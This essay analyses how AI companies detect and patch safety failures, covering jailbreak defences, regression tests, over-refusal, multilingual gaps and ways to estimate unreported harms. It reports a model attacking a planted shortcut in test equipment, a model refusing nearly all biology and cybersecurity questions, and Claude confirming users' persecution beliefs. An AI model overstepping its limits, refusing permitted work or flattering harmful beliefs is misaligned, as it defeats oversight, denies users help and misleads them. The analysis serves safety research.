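A regression test using Alciné's photographs would pass on every new version, whether or not the underlying software had improved, because Google removed the "gorilla" label. A more useful test would restore the label in private and count the errors, or look for other insulting mistakes that removing the label can't prevent. Google may have done this, but outsiders can't count those errors themselves because the app doesn't show the label.

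### How far a fix reaches

Researchers can measure whether a fix covers more than the reported case. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. They gave each defence a few successful examples of every kind to learn from, and a language model added up to 1,000 similar attacks per kind. They then tested the defences on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions that the defences hadn't seen.

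The best defence was a classifier that checked messages before they reached the model. After being trained on one real example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%.

A filter that looked for patterns in the text also cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage when the attacks changed. An added instruction sometimes worked better on the altered attacks than on the originals, but extra examples improved it very little. They helped the classifier much more. On average, 12% of all attacks succeeded against it without extra examples, and about 1.3% did with 1,000 per kind.

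These results were encouraging, but the researchers had written the altered attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues point out that a real attacker can study the new defence and look for a way around it. They also warn that this approach suits failures that do little harm each time. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, a company can't safely wait for the first example.

Later systems are designed to learn continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a test in which LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of plainly unsafe requests but did much worse against kinds of jailbreak absent from its training. The AdaptiveGuard system therefore looks for messages unlike its training data and updates itself when it finds them.

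*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese technology company Sangfor has used in its commercial filter since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models use the examples to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless messages, and the system retrains the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

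Because Sangfor repaired one threat at a time, its results show how much each update helped with threats it wasn't aimed at. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × harmful messages caught / (2 × harmful messages caught + harmful messages missed + harmless messages blocked)

A perfect filter scores 100%. The table lists six threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

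| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play requests | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

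Five updates for other threats raised the score on mathematical requests by 11 points, and the update for mathematical requests then raised it by another 28. The difference was largest for misinformation about territory, where the preceding update raised the score by three points and the update for that threat raised it by 74. Updates for other threats would therefore have raised the score on an unreported threat only a little.

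Each update did extend beyond the exact messages that prompted it. Ming and colleagues tested the three jailbreak styles with attacks that were reproduced from academic papers and not used in training. The update for mathematical requests, for example, raised the score on one set of these attacks from 77 to 92. A fix therefore seems to work quite well on other versions of the same problem but rather poorly on different problems.

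AdaptiveGuard did well on the jailbreaks in these tests but scored only 19 on misinformation about territory. Its detector looks for unusual messages, and the misinformation messages were written in ordinary language. This is a serious weakness for a system that triggers its own learning, because a lot of harmful text looks normal.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 threats that arose in two months. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, and staff had to take over. The system also handles only single messages and single exchanges, so it can't address a harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

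Sangfor's customers influence what it repairs because it learns of new categories of harm mainly through them, as when a bank notices that the filter has let through requests for help with gambling. People who have no contract with Sangfor can't report harms this way. Popularity has a similar influence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), another self-updating filter, which searches for collections of jailbreaks and chooses among them partly by how popular they are. Popular collections may well be more reliable, but an attack that has attracted less attention will tend to reach the filter later, even if it is just as dangerous.

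### The cost of refusing too much

A filter that blocked every message would stop every jailbreak, so any measure of a fix must also count the harmless requests the fix blocks.

In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the most dangerous requests, down from 5.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio's separate test found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 1% to 4.7% with Astra's safeguards on. Astra also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

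This may be a good tradeoff, because a biological attack could kill many people and the harmless requests in such tests are probably harder to judge than most people's questions about biology. But the people refused are mostly students and researchers with ordinary questions, and a single refusal is too minor to become an incident. A company that counts only reported harms will therefore hear far more about answers it should have blocked than about those it blocked by mistake.

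Stricter fixes don't always lead to more refusals. OpenAI found that Astra was safer than earlier models and, in general, less likely to refuse harmless requests. Sangfor's original filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages. Training on both harmful and harmless examples cut this to 1.7%, while the filter still caught about 98% of the harmful ones.

Peng and colleagues found that all five of their defences made models refuse more harmless requests. The classifier added the fewest refusals, partly because it was trained on the same collection of ordinary conversations they used to count refusals. It could add more for people whose conversations look different, such as those who write in a dialect that the collection lacks.

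### From findings to tests

After fixing a failure, a company can keep the finding as a test. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3, an image generator whose prompts come from a language model that rewrites users' requests. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI selected some of the areas where red teamers had found gaps and had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. GPT-4 also checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to be acceptable.

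GPT-4 can expand a few people's prompts into a large test that runs for years at little cost. Because it produces variations on what those people thought of, their choices matter more than they would in a single exercise.

OpenAI reran jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on known attacks also didn't produce a working exploit in OpenAI's hacking benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and had to add further protections.

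Old tests are still worth running, because engineers may not have fixed a known failure, and retraining can bring back one they did fix. Ahmad and colleagues caution that a finding describes one version of a system at one time. Ren and colleagues, however, describe a manager who told testers to ignore any attack documented online, assuming the engineers would already have fixed it.

A stored test can mislead if the model was trained on prompts like those in the test. OpenAI reduces this risk in its fixed jailbreak tests by having a separate attack program, whose output it doesn't use for training, write half the prompts. A high score on that half is better evidence that what the model learned generalizes.

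OpenAI also turns users' complaints into tests. It collects conversations in which people flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measures whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error. This distinction would have been useful for Google Photos, because a model can stop repeating the reported mistake and still make others of the same kind.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to new tests as well. In one, OpenAI gives a model very hard hacking problems and plants a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises around this test. It cautions that a model that left two planted targets alone might still overstep its limits elsewhere.

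Companies also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests from Astra's system card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. This makes sense for comparing new models, but running the tests could reveal that an old failure has returned. OpenAI may still run them privately.

### The mathematics of searching where failures turned up before

Findings also influence where a company looks for failures next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a similar process in software that decides where to send police. Officers record crimes where they patrol, so a district that gets more patrols produces more records, which the software then uses to plan the next patrols.

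Their model, an urn of coloured balls, can be applied to AI testing. Suppose a company tests for two harms, A and B. It puts three balls in the urn for A and one for B, because its testers have found A more often so far. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and spends the day testing for the harm it represents. If they find a failure, they add another ball for that harm.

Assume that A and B are equally common, so that a day's testing is equally likely to find either. A's share of the balls starts at 75%. The next find is of A with probability 3/4, which raises the share to 4/5, and of B with probability 1/4, which lowers it to 3/5. The expected share is therefore

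(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4.

The same thing happens at every later step. If the urn holds n balls and A's share is x, the expected share after the next find is

x × (nx + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − x) × nx/(n + 1) = x.

A's expected share thus stays at 75%, although it should be 50%. More testing doesn't correct the mistake, because the company collects evidence in proportion to what it already believes.

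The 75% is an average over many companies that start in the same position. The share of testing that goes to A settles at a different level in each company, following a Beta(3,1) distribution, so the chance that it settles below s is s³. About one company in eight would end up testing for A less than half the time (0.5³ = 0.125), and 27% would test for it more than nine-tenths of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Staff at a company in the second group would have at least nine times as many finds of A as of B, and could easily take this as proof that A was the more common harm.

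If the true crime rates in two districts differ even slightly, the urn model eventually sends officers only to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model converged on sending all of them there.

A runaway can take a very long time, though. Suppose a day's testing finds A 11% of the time and B 10% of the time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, A's share would take about 590,000 finds to rise from 75% to 90%. If testers find A twice as easily as B, the same rise takes about 26 finds. Small differences in the true rate are therefore unlikely to cause a runaway within the life of any AI product, but large ones could do so quickly.

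The slow pace also makes old mistakes last longer. If harm B were slightly more common than harm A, at 11% to 10%, it would eventually overtake A, but it would take about 354,000 finds just to reach an equal share.

### What outside reports and a correction can do

Police also hear about crimes from residents, just as AI companies hear about failures from users. Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it, even if people report crimes in both districts at the true rates. Their equations can be used to work out what would happen to A and B if the company weighted outside reports and its own finds equally.

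| True rates | Outside reports | A's eventual share | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | Accurate | 50% | 50% |
| A twice as common | Accurate | 73% | 67% |
| A and B equal | B reported half as often as A | 67% | 50% |
| A and B equal | B never reported | 100% | 50% |

Accurate reports help a great deal, and when the harms are equally common they fully correct the company's bad start. But if outsiders never report B, their reports make matters worse by raising A's expected share to 100%. It would have stayed at 75% without any reports. Ensign and colleagues assumed accurate reporting in their main results and warned that their remedy might fail without it.

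The remedy is to count a find for less if it comes from a place that gets more searches. If the company spends 75% of its time on A, it should discard 75% of its finds of A at random and 25% of its finds of B. It then adds balls at the following rates:

- **A:** 0.75 × rate of A × 0.25
- **B:** 0.25 × rate of B × 0.75

The amounts of searching cancel out, leaving only the true rates, so the urn moves towards the correct shares. A company could do this without throwing information away by giving each find less weight the more time it spends testing for that harm. This amounts to comparing finds per hour of testing instead of total finds.

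This correction is easy to make if the company has recorded its testers' hours, but it has no effect on a harm that nobody tests for, because there are no finds to reweight. It also treats all finds as equally serious. A company would have to account for severity separately, since one route to a biological weapon matters more than any number of rude jokes.

### Whether testing budgets really behave like the urn

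Some practices at AI companies resemble the urn model. OpenAI plans its red teaming and builds its safety tests partly around earlier models' failures, and GuardrailAgent learns from attacks that are already popular.

Companies fix what they find, which is a large difference from the policing model, where finding a crime doesn't make the next one less likely. If a company repairs harm A after each find, A should become harder to find, and the urn should gain balls for it more slowly. Harm B, which nobody has repaired, would gradually become easier to find than A and take up more of the budget. This happens only if the fixes work and the company still tests for B sometimes.

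Automated testing also reduces the competition. Once OpenAI has a stored test for A, rerunning it takes little effort and needn't take time from anyone looking for B. The urn describes expert testers' hours better than it describes automated tests, because those hours are scarce.

Companies also deliberately search in new places. OpenAI gives some red teamers open-ended instructions, and Sangfor's system looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the filter's training data. After each update, the system recalculates what counts as far, so a harm the filter has learned no longer stands out. This pushes the search away from past finds, the opposite of what happens in the urn. But the system alerts staff only when it finds a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations, so a rarer harm, or one among a small group of users, might not trigger an alert.

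The urn model proves that a search guided only by its own past finds can stay wrong indefinitely, but it doesn't show that any company searches this way. To settle that, we would need to know how many hours a company's testers spent on each harm, what failures they found, and how the next budget changed. No AI company appears to have published these figures. A company that has them could check its own search by dividing the number of failures found for each harm by the hours spent on it. If it found more failures per hour for harm B than for harm A but spent most of its time on A, and A wasn't more serious, it would have good reason to move some testers to B.

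## Whether the harms left unpatched form a pattern

### What would prove a blind spot

Proving that a harm is in a blind spot requires comparing it with one that is equally frequent, severe and hard to fix. Ignoring any of these conditions can make a fair company look biased. Suppose a company fixes 80% of easy failures and 20% of hard ones, regardless of who reported them. If three-quarters of the failures in the news are easy but only a quarter of the obscure ones are, it will fix 65% of the failures in the news (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and 35% of the obscure ones. The company would seem to favor failures in the news, even though the gap is entirely due to how hard the failures are to fix.

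A fair comparison requires data on how often each harm happens, how severe it is, how hard it is to fix, and when the company learned of it and fixed it. No public dataset contains all of this. Incident databases can't give true frequencies, because a harm has to pass six filters to be recorded. Studies of companies' responses record the changes that reporters mentioned, but not how difficult those changes were. Companies know more about difficulty and timing but publish little of it, and they may not know how often unreported harms occur either. Severity is a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed way to compare months of loneliness with a leaked bank password.

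The existing studies can therefore show which harms get less attention or protection, but not that a company would have fixed them sooner if someone else had reported them.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. Most came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers labelled each incident with the failure most directly involved.

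| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Errors by the model or its software | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Such software will always make some mistakes, but nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. A test of the detector alone could measure how often it was wrong, but not how the school would respond to an alert.

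Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models can't by itself anticipate the harms most often reported for children. That is plausible, but despite the paper's title, they didn't compare the incidents with the contents of any benchmark. The 15% may also understate how much model testing could catch, because the largest group includes 146 incidents involving overreliance on AI or a misleadingly humanlike design, and OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance in simulated conversations. The two people who classified each incident agreed only moderately about the type of failure (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers treat these results as provisional.

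### What public safety tests leave out

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the tests. It draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets, which are stored collections of prompts for attacking models. Nineteen had studied only exchanges of one message and one answer. All 22 had backgrounds in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming. The researchers conclude that this work tends to overlook the kind of user, the setting and the type of interaction.

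Ten of the 22 participants had reused existing datasets, and so adopted other people's ideas of harm. One participant concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another, building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Such choices are often sensible for one project, but they can last for years as other researchers reuse the data. A large dataset may also cover less than it seems to. One participant found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly rewordings of the same ones.

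Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about companies' private tests. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced a set of longer conversations about election integrity, in which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Still, outsiders depend largely on public tests to check companies' claims, and *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that most did not reflect how people use language models.

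### The language gap

Researchers can compare harms more fairly across languages than across most other categories. They can ask a model the same dangerous question in English and Swahili, which keeps the severity of the harm roughly constant, and they don't have to wait for a user or newspaper to report a failure.

Most safety research has focused on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers had studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, and that the gap was widening. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

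Languages with little digital text get even less attention, although some have many speakers. Bengali, which researchers often put in this group, has about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only seven focused on such languages. Nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks they examined did, which suggests that the data can be collected. The contrast may be exaggerated, because they included the ability benchmarks partly as examples of good methods.

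Many multilingual tests rely at least partly on prompts translated from English, which can miss local dangers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one of them, when answering in Hausa, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. Someone writing test questions in English would be unlikely to ask about those products.

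Existing benchmarks also tend to check only whether a model refuses a request, according to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026). They therefore miss answers in which the model accepts a user's dangerous assumption, such as that a medicine is harmless at any dose.

Judging the answers can also be difficult. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described a model's replies when asked whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. The English reply warned that the user's sight would inevitably be ruined and added, sarcastically, that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A test for insults would catch only the English reply, and a test for bad health advice might flag both.

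### How large the gap is now

Older studies found that protection differed greatly between languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data, but companies have since replaced those models.

A later comparison, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. Government institutes from several countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using about 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. Both models' safety results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection was slightly weaker even in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training data.

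A gap of that size can still matter, because if reviewers accept 90% of a model's answers in English and 80% in Telugu, Telugu speakers get unacceptable answers twice as often as English speakers. The reviewers also found that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning and then partial or suggestive harmful instructions. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few reviewers for most languages, so small differences between particular languages are unreliable.

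Safety training can also make answers to harmless questions worse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four open models with altered versions whose tendency to refuse had been largely disabled. Both versions answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. The extra cost of safety training for a language was

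extra cost = how often the judge preferred the altered model in that language − how often it did so in English.

Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English. In many cases it also reduced harmful answers less, so speakers of those languages got less protection and less help. In Chinese, safety improved nearly as much as in English, but most models still lost more helpfulness. One model, Qwen3, lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there.

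Much of the loss would be hard for a user to notice. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of it; the safety-trained models answered, but with less practical detail. A Korean speaker who gets a slightly vaguer answer has no refusal to complain about and no reason to suspect that the English answer was better.

The evidence on weaker protection is less clear. Yoon and colleagues measured how much safety training reduced harmful answers, so a language could show a small improvement because the altered model gave fewer harmful answers in that language before the training. They also relied on machine translations and AI judges.

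All six models in these two studies were more than a year old by December 2026, so they may be a poor guide to the latest commercial models, which most people use.

Difficulty explains some of the language gap, because a model has less text to learn from in Hausa than in English. But some fixes already work. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a filter for nine Southeast Asian languages that improved the defence success rate by 48% over LlamaGuard. For most languages with little data, researchers detected toxic text better by translating it into English before classifying it than by using a multilingual classifier.

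Differences in the number of users might justify some of the remaining gap. If far fewer people use a chatbot in Hausa than in English, a company can prevent more harm by improving its English safeguards first. The language studies come close to a fair test, but they don't measure how often people encounter the harm in each language or how long companies take to fix it.

### Safeguards that came before a disaster

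Safeguards against biological weapons don't fit well with the idea that companies mostly fix what embarrasses them. OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's testers, including specialists in biological risk, three months before ChatGPT appeared, so a ChatGPT scandal can't have prompted the recruiting. Companies have since added safeguards and bounties, even though there has been no biological disaster involving AI.

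According to its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Anthropic took this precaution as far as releasing the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

These safeguards can make a model much less useful. According to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a separate test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% and passed work to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic may partly want to avoid a future scandal, but it clearly acted before one happened.

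Cybersecurity is a less clear case. Hackers had already caused many public disasters without AI, so companies didn't have to imagine the damage. Experts' fears seem to have led to the first safeguards, while incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face influenced some of the later ones.

### Harms that are neither feared nor newsworthy

If experts' fears and news coverage both lead to fixes, the harms most likely to remain should be those that experts don't expect and reporters don't cover. The Hausa advice about toxic products is a good example, because a reporter in London would probably never hear of it and a threat model for biological weapons wouldn't include it.

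Emotional dependence on chatbots fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI had listed the closely related risk of overreliance two years before it said it had no launch test for emotional reliance. Knowing about a harm is therefore not enough to get it patched if nobody builds a test for it that can delay a release.

Such a test is hard to design. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that workshop experts considered red teaming useful for known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. For example, a chatbot's answers might, over weeks, make it the centre of someone's life even though a reviewer would accept each one.

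Dependence reaches the news when it leads to a death or a lawsuit. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, addiction or compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm, accounting for 79 of 409 incidents. So the databases capture some chronic harm, although the researchers think the databases probably under-count it.

The history of dependence supports a modified version of the prediction. A chronic harm can get attention once some cases end in acute harm, and the response may then concentrate on those cases. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance suggest that the response can extend beyond them, although testing for a harm doesn't fix it.

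One or two examples can't establish a general pattern, especially when people chose them because they already looked neglected. Testing the prediction also risks circular reasoning, because nobody can list the harms that neither experts nor reporters have noticed. A researcher needs another way to find those harms first.

### Other reasons a harm might remain

Some neglected harms are harder to fix. A filter can often recognise a request about a pathogen from a single message, but no single message shows that someone has become dependent on a chatbot. Users may also enjoy the behaviour that harms them, as when they gave flattering answers good ratings. These difficulties probably explain a good part of the difference between biological safeguards and safeguards against dependence.

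Severity may be another reason, since most cases of dependence are probably far milder than a biological attack. But some end in death, and nobody has reliably counted the rest, so the total harm could be large even if the average case is mild.

A company may also prioritize harms that could cost it money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied this using companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies registered with the commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after each one, and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

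In half of the incidents, the company hadn't disclosed the relevant risk in either filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

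The difference also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. Allmendinger and colleagues think one reason is that harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a legal claim.

Legal costs can change what a company does as well as what it discloses. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. By contrast, Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of people relying too much on their chatbots or using them unsafely.

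The filings can't show whether companies fixed these harms. A company can warn investors about a flaw and leave it in place, or repair one that it never mentions. The study also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't registered with the commission. But if companies do fix a harm sooner because its victims can sue, they have a blind spot for equally serious harms whose victims can't. Legal cost could explain blind spots instead of press coverage, but if harms go unpatched because they are harder to fix or less severe, there may be no blind spot.

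Companies may also fix many harms without announcing it. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. Unannounced fixes are less of a problem for the language studies than for studies that count announced fixes, because the language researchers tested the models directly, and a fix that worked would have shown up in their results.

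### Whether companies should wait for incidents

There is a reasonable case for reactive patching. An incident is evidence that a harm can happen outside a laboratory, while testers can imagine thousands of harms that never will. Testing for each imagined harm takes time, and each safeguard may make the product worse for users with no bad intent, as the refusals by Claude Fable 5 illustrate. Also, a company that runs its own model can often change it for everyone within days, so waiting for a report may do little damage.

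Waiting for complaints before patching works best for harms that are small, visible and easy to reverse. A company can safely do this with an app that sometimes mislabels a cat, but it can't safely wait for the first biological attack. If a safeguard had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing an attack that would kill 100,000 people, it would save 100 lives on average. But nobody knows the chance very well. If it were one in a million, the same safeguard would save 0.1 lives on average, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

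Waiting for incidents also works badly when a harm produces none or its victims can't easily report it. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform had to report each of the 1,331 incidents in the study by Jiao and colleagues, and none came from a child's own account.

Looking for harms before they cause incidents isn't always expensive, either. The government institutes used a little over 6,000 translated prompts to test nine languages besides English, which a large AI company could easily afford. The company would only have to check whether harms it already prevents in English also occur in languages such as Telugu, not predict new kinds of harm.

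### Harm classes compared

"Paid for" in the table means companies have offered bounties for reports of the harm. "Known to be fixed" is based only on published evidence, so companies may have done more.

| Harm | Looked for by experts | Paid for | Reported in the news | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, up to $50,000 | No comparable disaster | Mostly, in tests of recent models |
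| Help with hacking | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, for some jailbreaks | Yes | Partly; testers still find jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Partly; a complete fix may be impossible |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | Yes | Rarely | Often | In some cases |
| Misinformation, including about elections | Yes | Rarely | Often | Partly; Anthropic reports progress on elections |
| Advice on self-harm | Yes, since before GPT-4's release | Rarely | Yes, especially after deaths | Partly |
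| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Yes, but tests came late | No known reward | Mostly after deaths or lawsuits | Unclear; companies have added tests and break reminders |
| Sexual images of real people | At some companies | No known reward | Often | At some companies; other software still makes them |
| Weaker protection outside English | Mostly by academics and governments | No known reward | Rarely | Not in the open models tested |
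| Local dangers, such as toxic products recommended in Hausa | Rarely | No known reward | Rarely | Unknown |

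## How to find and count harms that nobody has reported

A company can count the failures that people report, but it also needs to estimate how many go unreported. Biologists have a similar problem when counting the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the fish.

### Estimating what two searches missed

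Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, and a company could use it to count flaws in a model. Suppose two red teams work independently. The first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If the second team found the same share of the first team's flaws as of all flaws, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, where N is the total. Therefore

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 of those are the same, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 75 between them, so an estimated 25 remain. If they share only five, the estimated total is 500.

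The formula is reliable only if at least one team is about equally likely to find any of the flaws. Suppose a model has 200 flaws, 60 of them prominent because experts worry about them and newspapers cover them. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each prominent flaw, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 140 obscure ones. On average:

- Each team finds 60 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.1 = 62 flaws.
- Both teams find the same 60 × 0.8² + 140 × 0.1² ≈ 40.
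- Together they find 62 + 62 − 40 = 84.

The formula gives a total of about 96 (62 × 62 / 40), which suggests that 12 flaws remain unfound. In fact 116 remain, about 113 of them obscure. This can happen even if the teams never share notes, as long as they worry about the same things.

A separate estimate for the obscure flaws would be right if the counts matched their averages, but it would depend on one or two shared finds. If each team finds 14 obscure flaws, the estimate is 196 when they share one and 98 when they share two. If they share none, the formula gives no answer. The estimate would also require knowing beforehand which flaws were obscure.

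Making one search equally likely to find prominent and obscure flaws would help more. If the second team had a 30% chance of finding each of the 200 flaws, it would find 60, including about 18.6 of the first team's 62. The estimate would be 62 × 60 / 18.6 = 200, which is correct even though the first team is as biased as before. Recruiting testers with different backgrounds may bring a company a little closer to this, though it places some burden on the testers.

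*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the method undercounts infections when a case in one source is more likely to be in another, and recommends using at least three sources. The three main AI incident databases would be a poor choice because they all depend heavily on the press and would tend to miss the same harms.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a related problem, counting AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. Separate software kept the true count. The main test used three records of the agents' actions. Two were different kinds of activity log, which lost entries when the components carrying them stopped and restarted. The third was what the agents had left behind, such as changed data and sent messages. The method's 95% interval contained the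 true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded count as failures. Without the third record, it did so in only 10 of the 277.

The third record helped because it didn't depend on the components that failed. But in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record couldn't show, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an analyst who saw only the estimate would have had no warning.

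Matching records was another difficulty. In one simulated setting, the interval contained the true count 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier, but only 40% when Theodoro matched actions by their effects. Flaws in a language model have no such identifiers, so two teams may describe the same flaw differently or give two flaws the same name, and either mistake changes the estimate of how many flaws remain. A company should treat a low estimate as weak evidence that few remain, especially if both searches began with the same list of risks.

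### Sampling real conversations

A random sample of conversations includes people who never complained, so reviewing it can reveal harms that nobody has recognised or reported. It can also show how often harms occur, which incident databases can't.

To find and count unreported harms, Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it later renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The tool groups similar summaries, a second model describes each group, and a third checks the descriptions for private information. Staff can then look at patterns without reading the conversations.

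Some abuse is visible only in patterns across conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after giving Claude control of a computer desktop that October.

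The tool also showed where Anthropic's filters were wrong. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. False positives rarely lead to an incident report, so sampling may be one of the few ways to count them.

But a model scored how worrying the conversations were, and Anthropic treated those scores as correct when checking the filters. If neither the model nor the filters detect an insult in a regional dialect, the comparison won't reveal it. *Clio* also warns that the tool can't prove a harm is absent, and that it can't find rare but serious misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

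Languages that are rare in a company's data need separate samples. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in Hausa, and one in 1,000 of those recommends a toxic product. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 100 in Hausa and probably no such recommendation. To find about 100 of these recommendations, the company would need 100,000 conversations in Hausa.

### Harms that users like

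Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some cases Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that people were persecuting them. In others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, and some of those users later regretted it.

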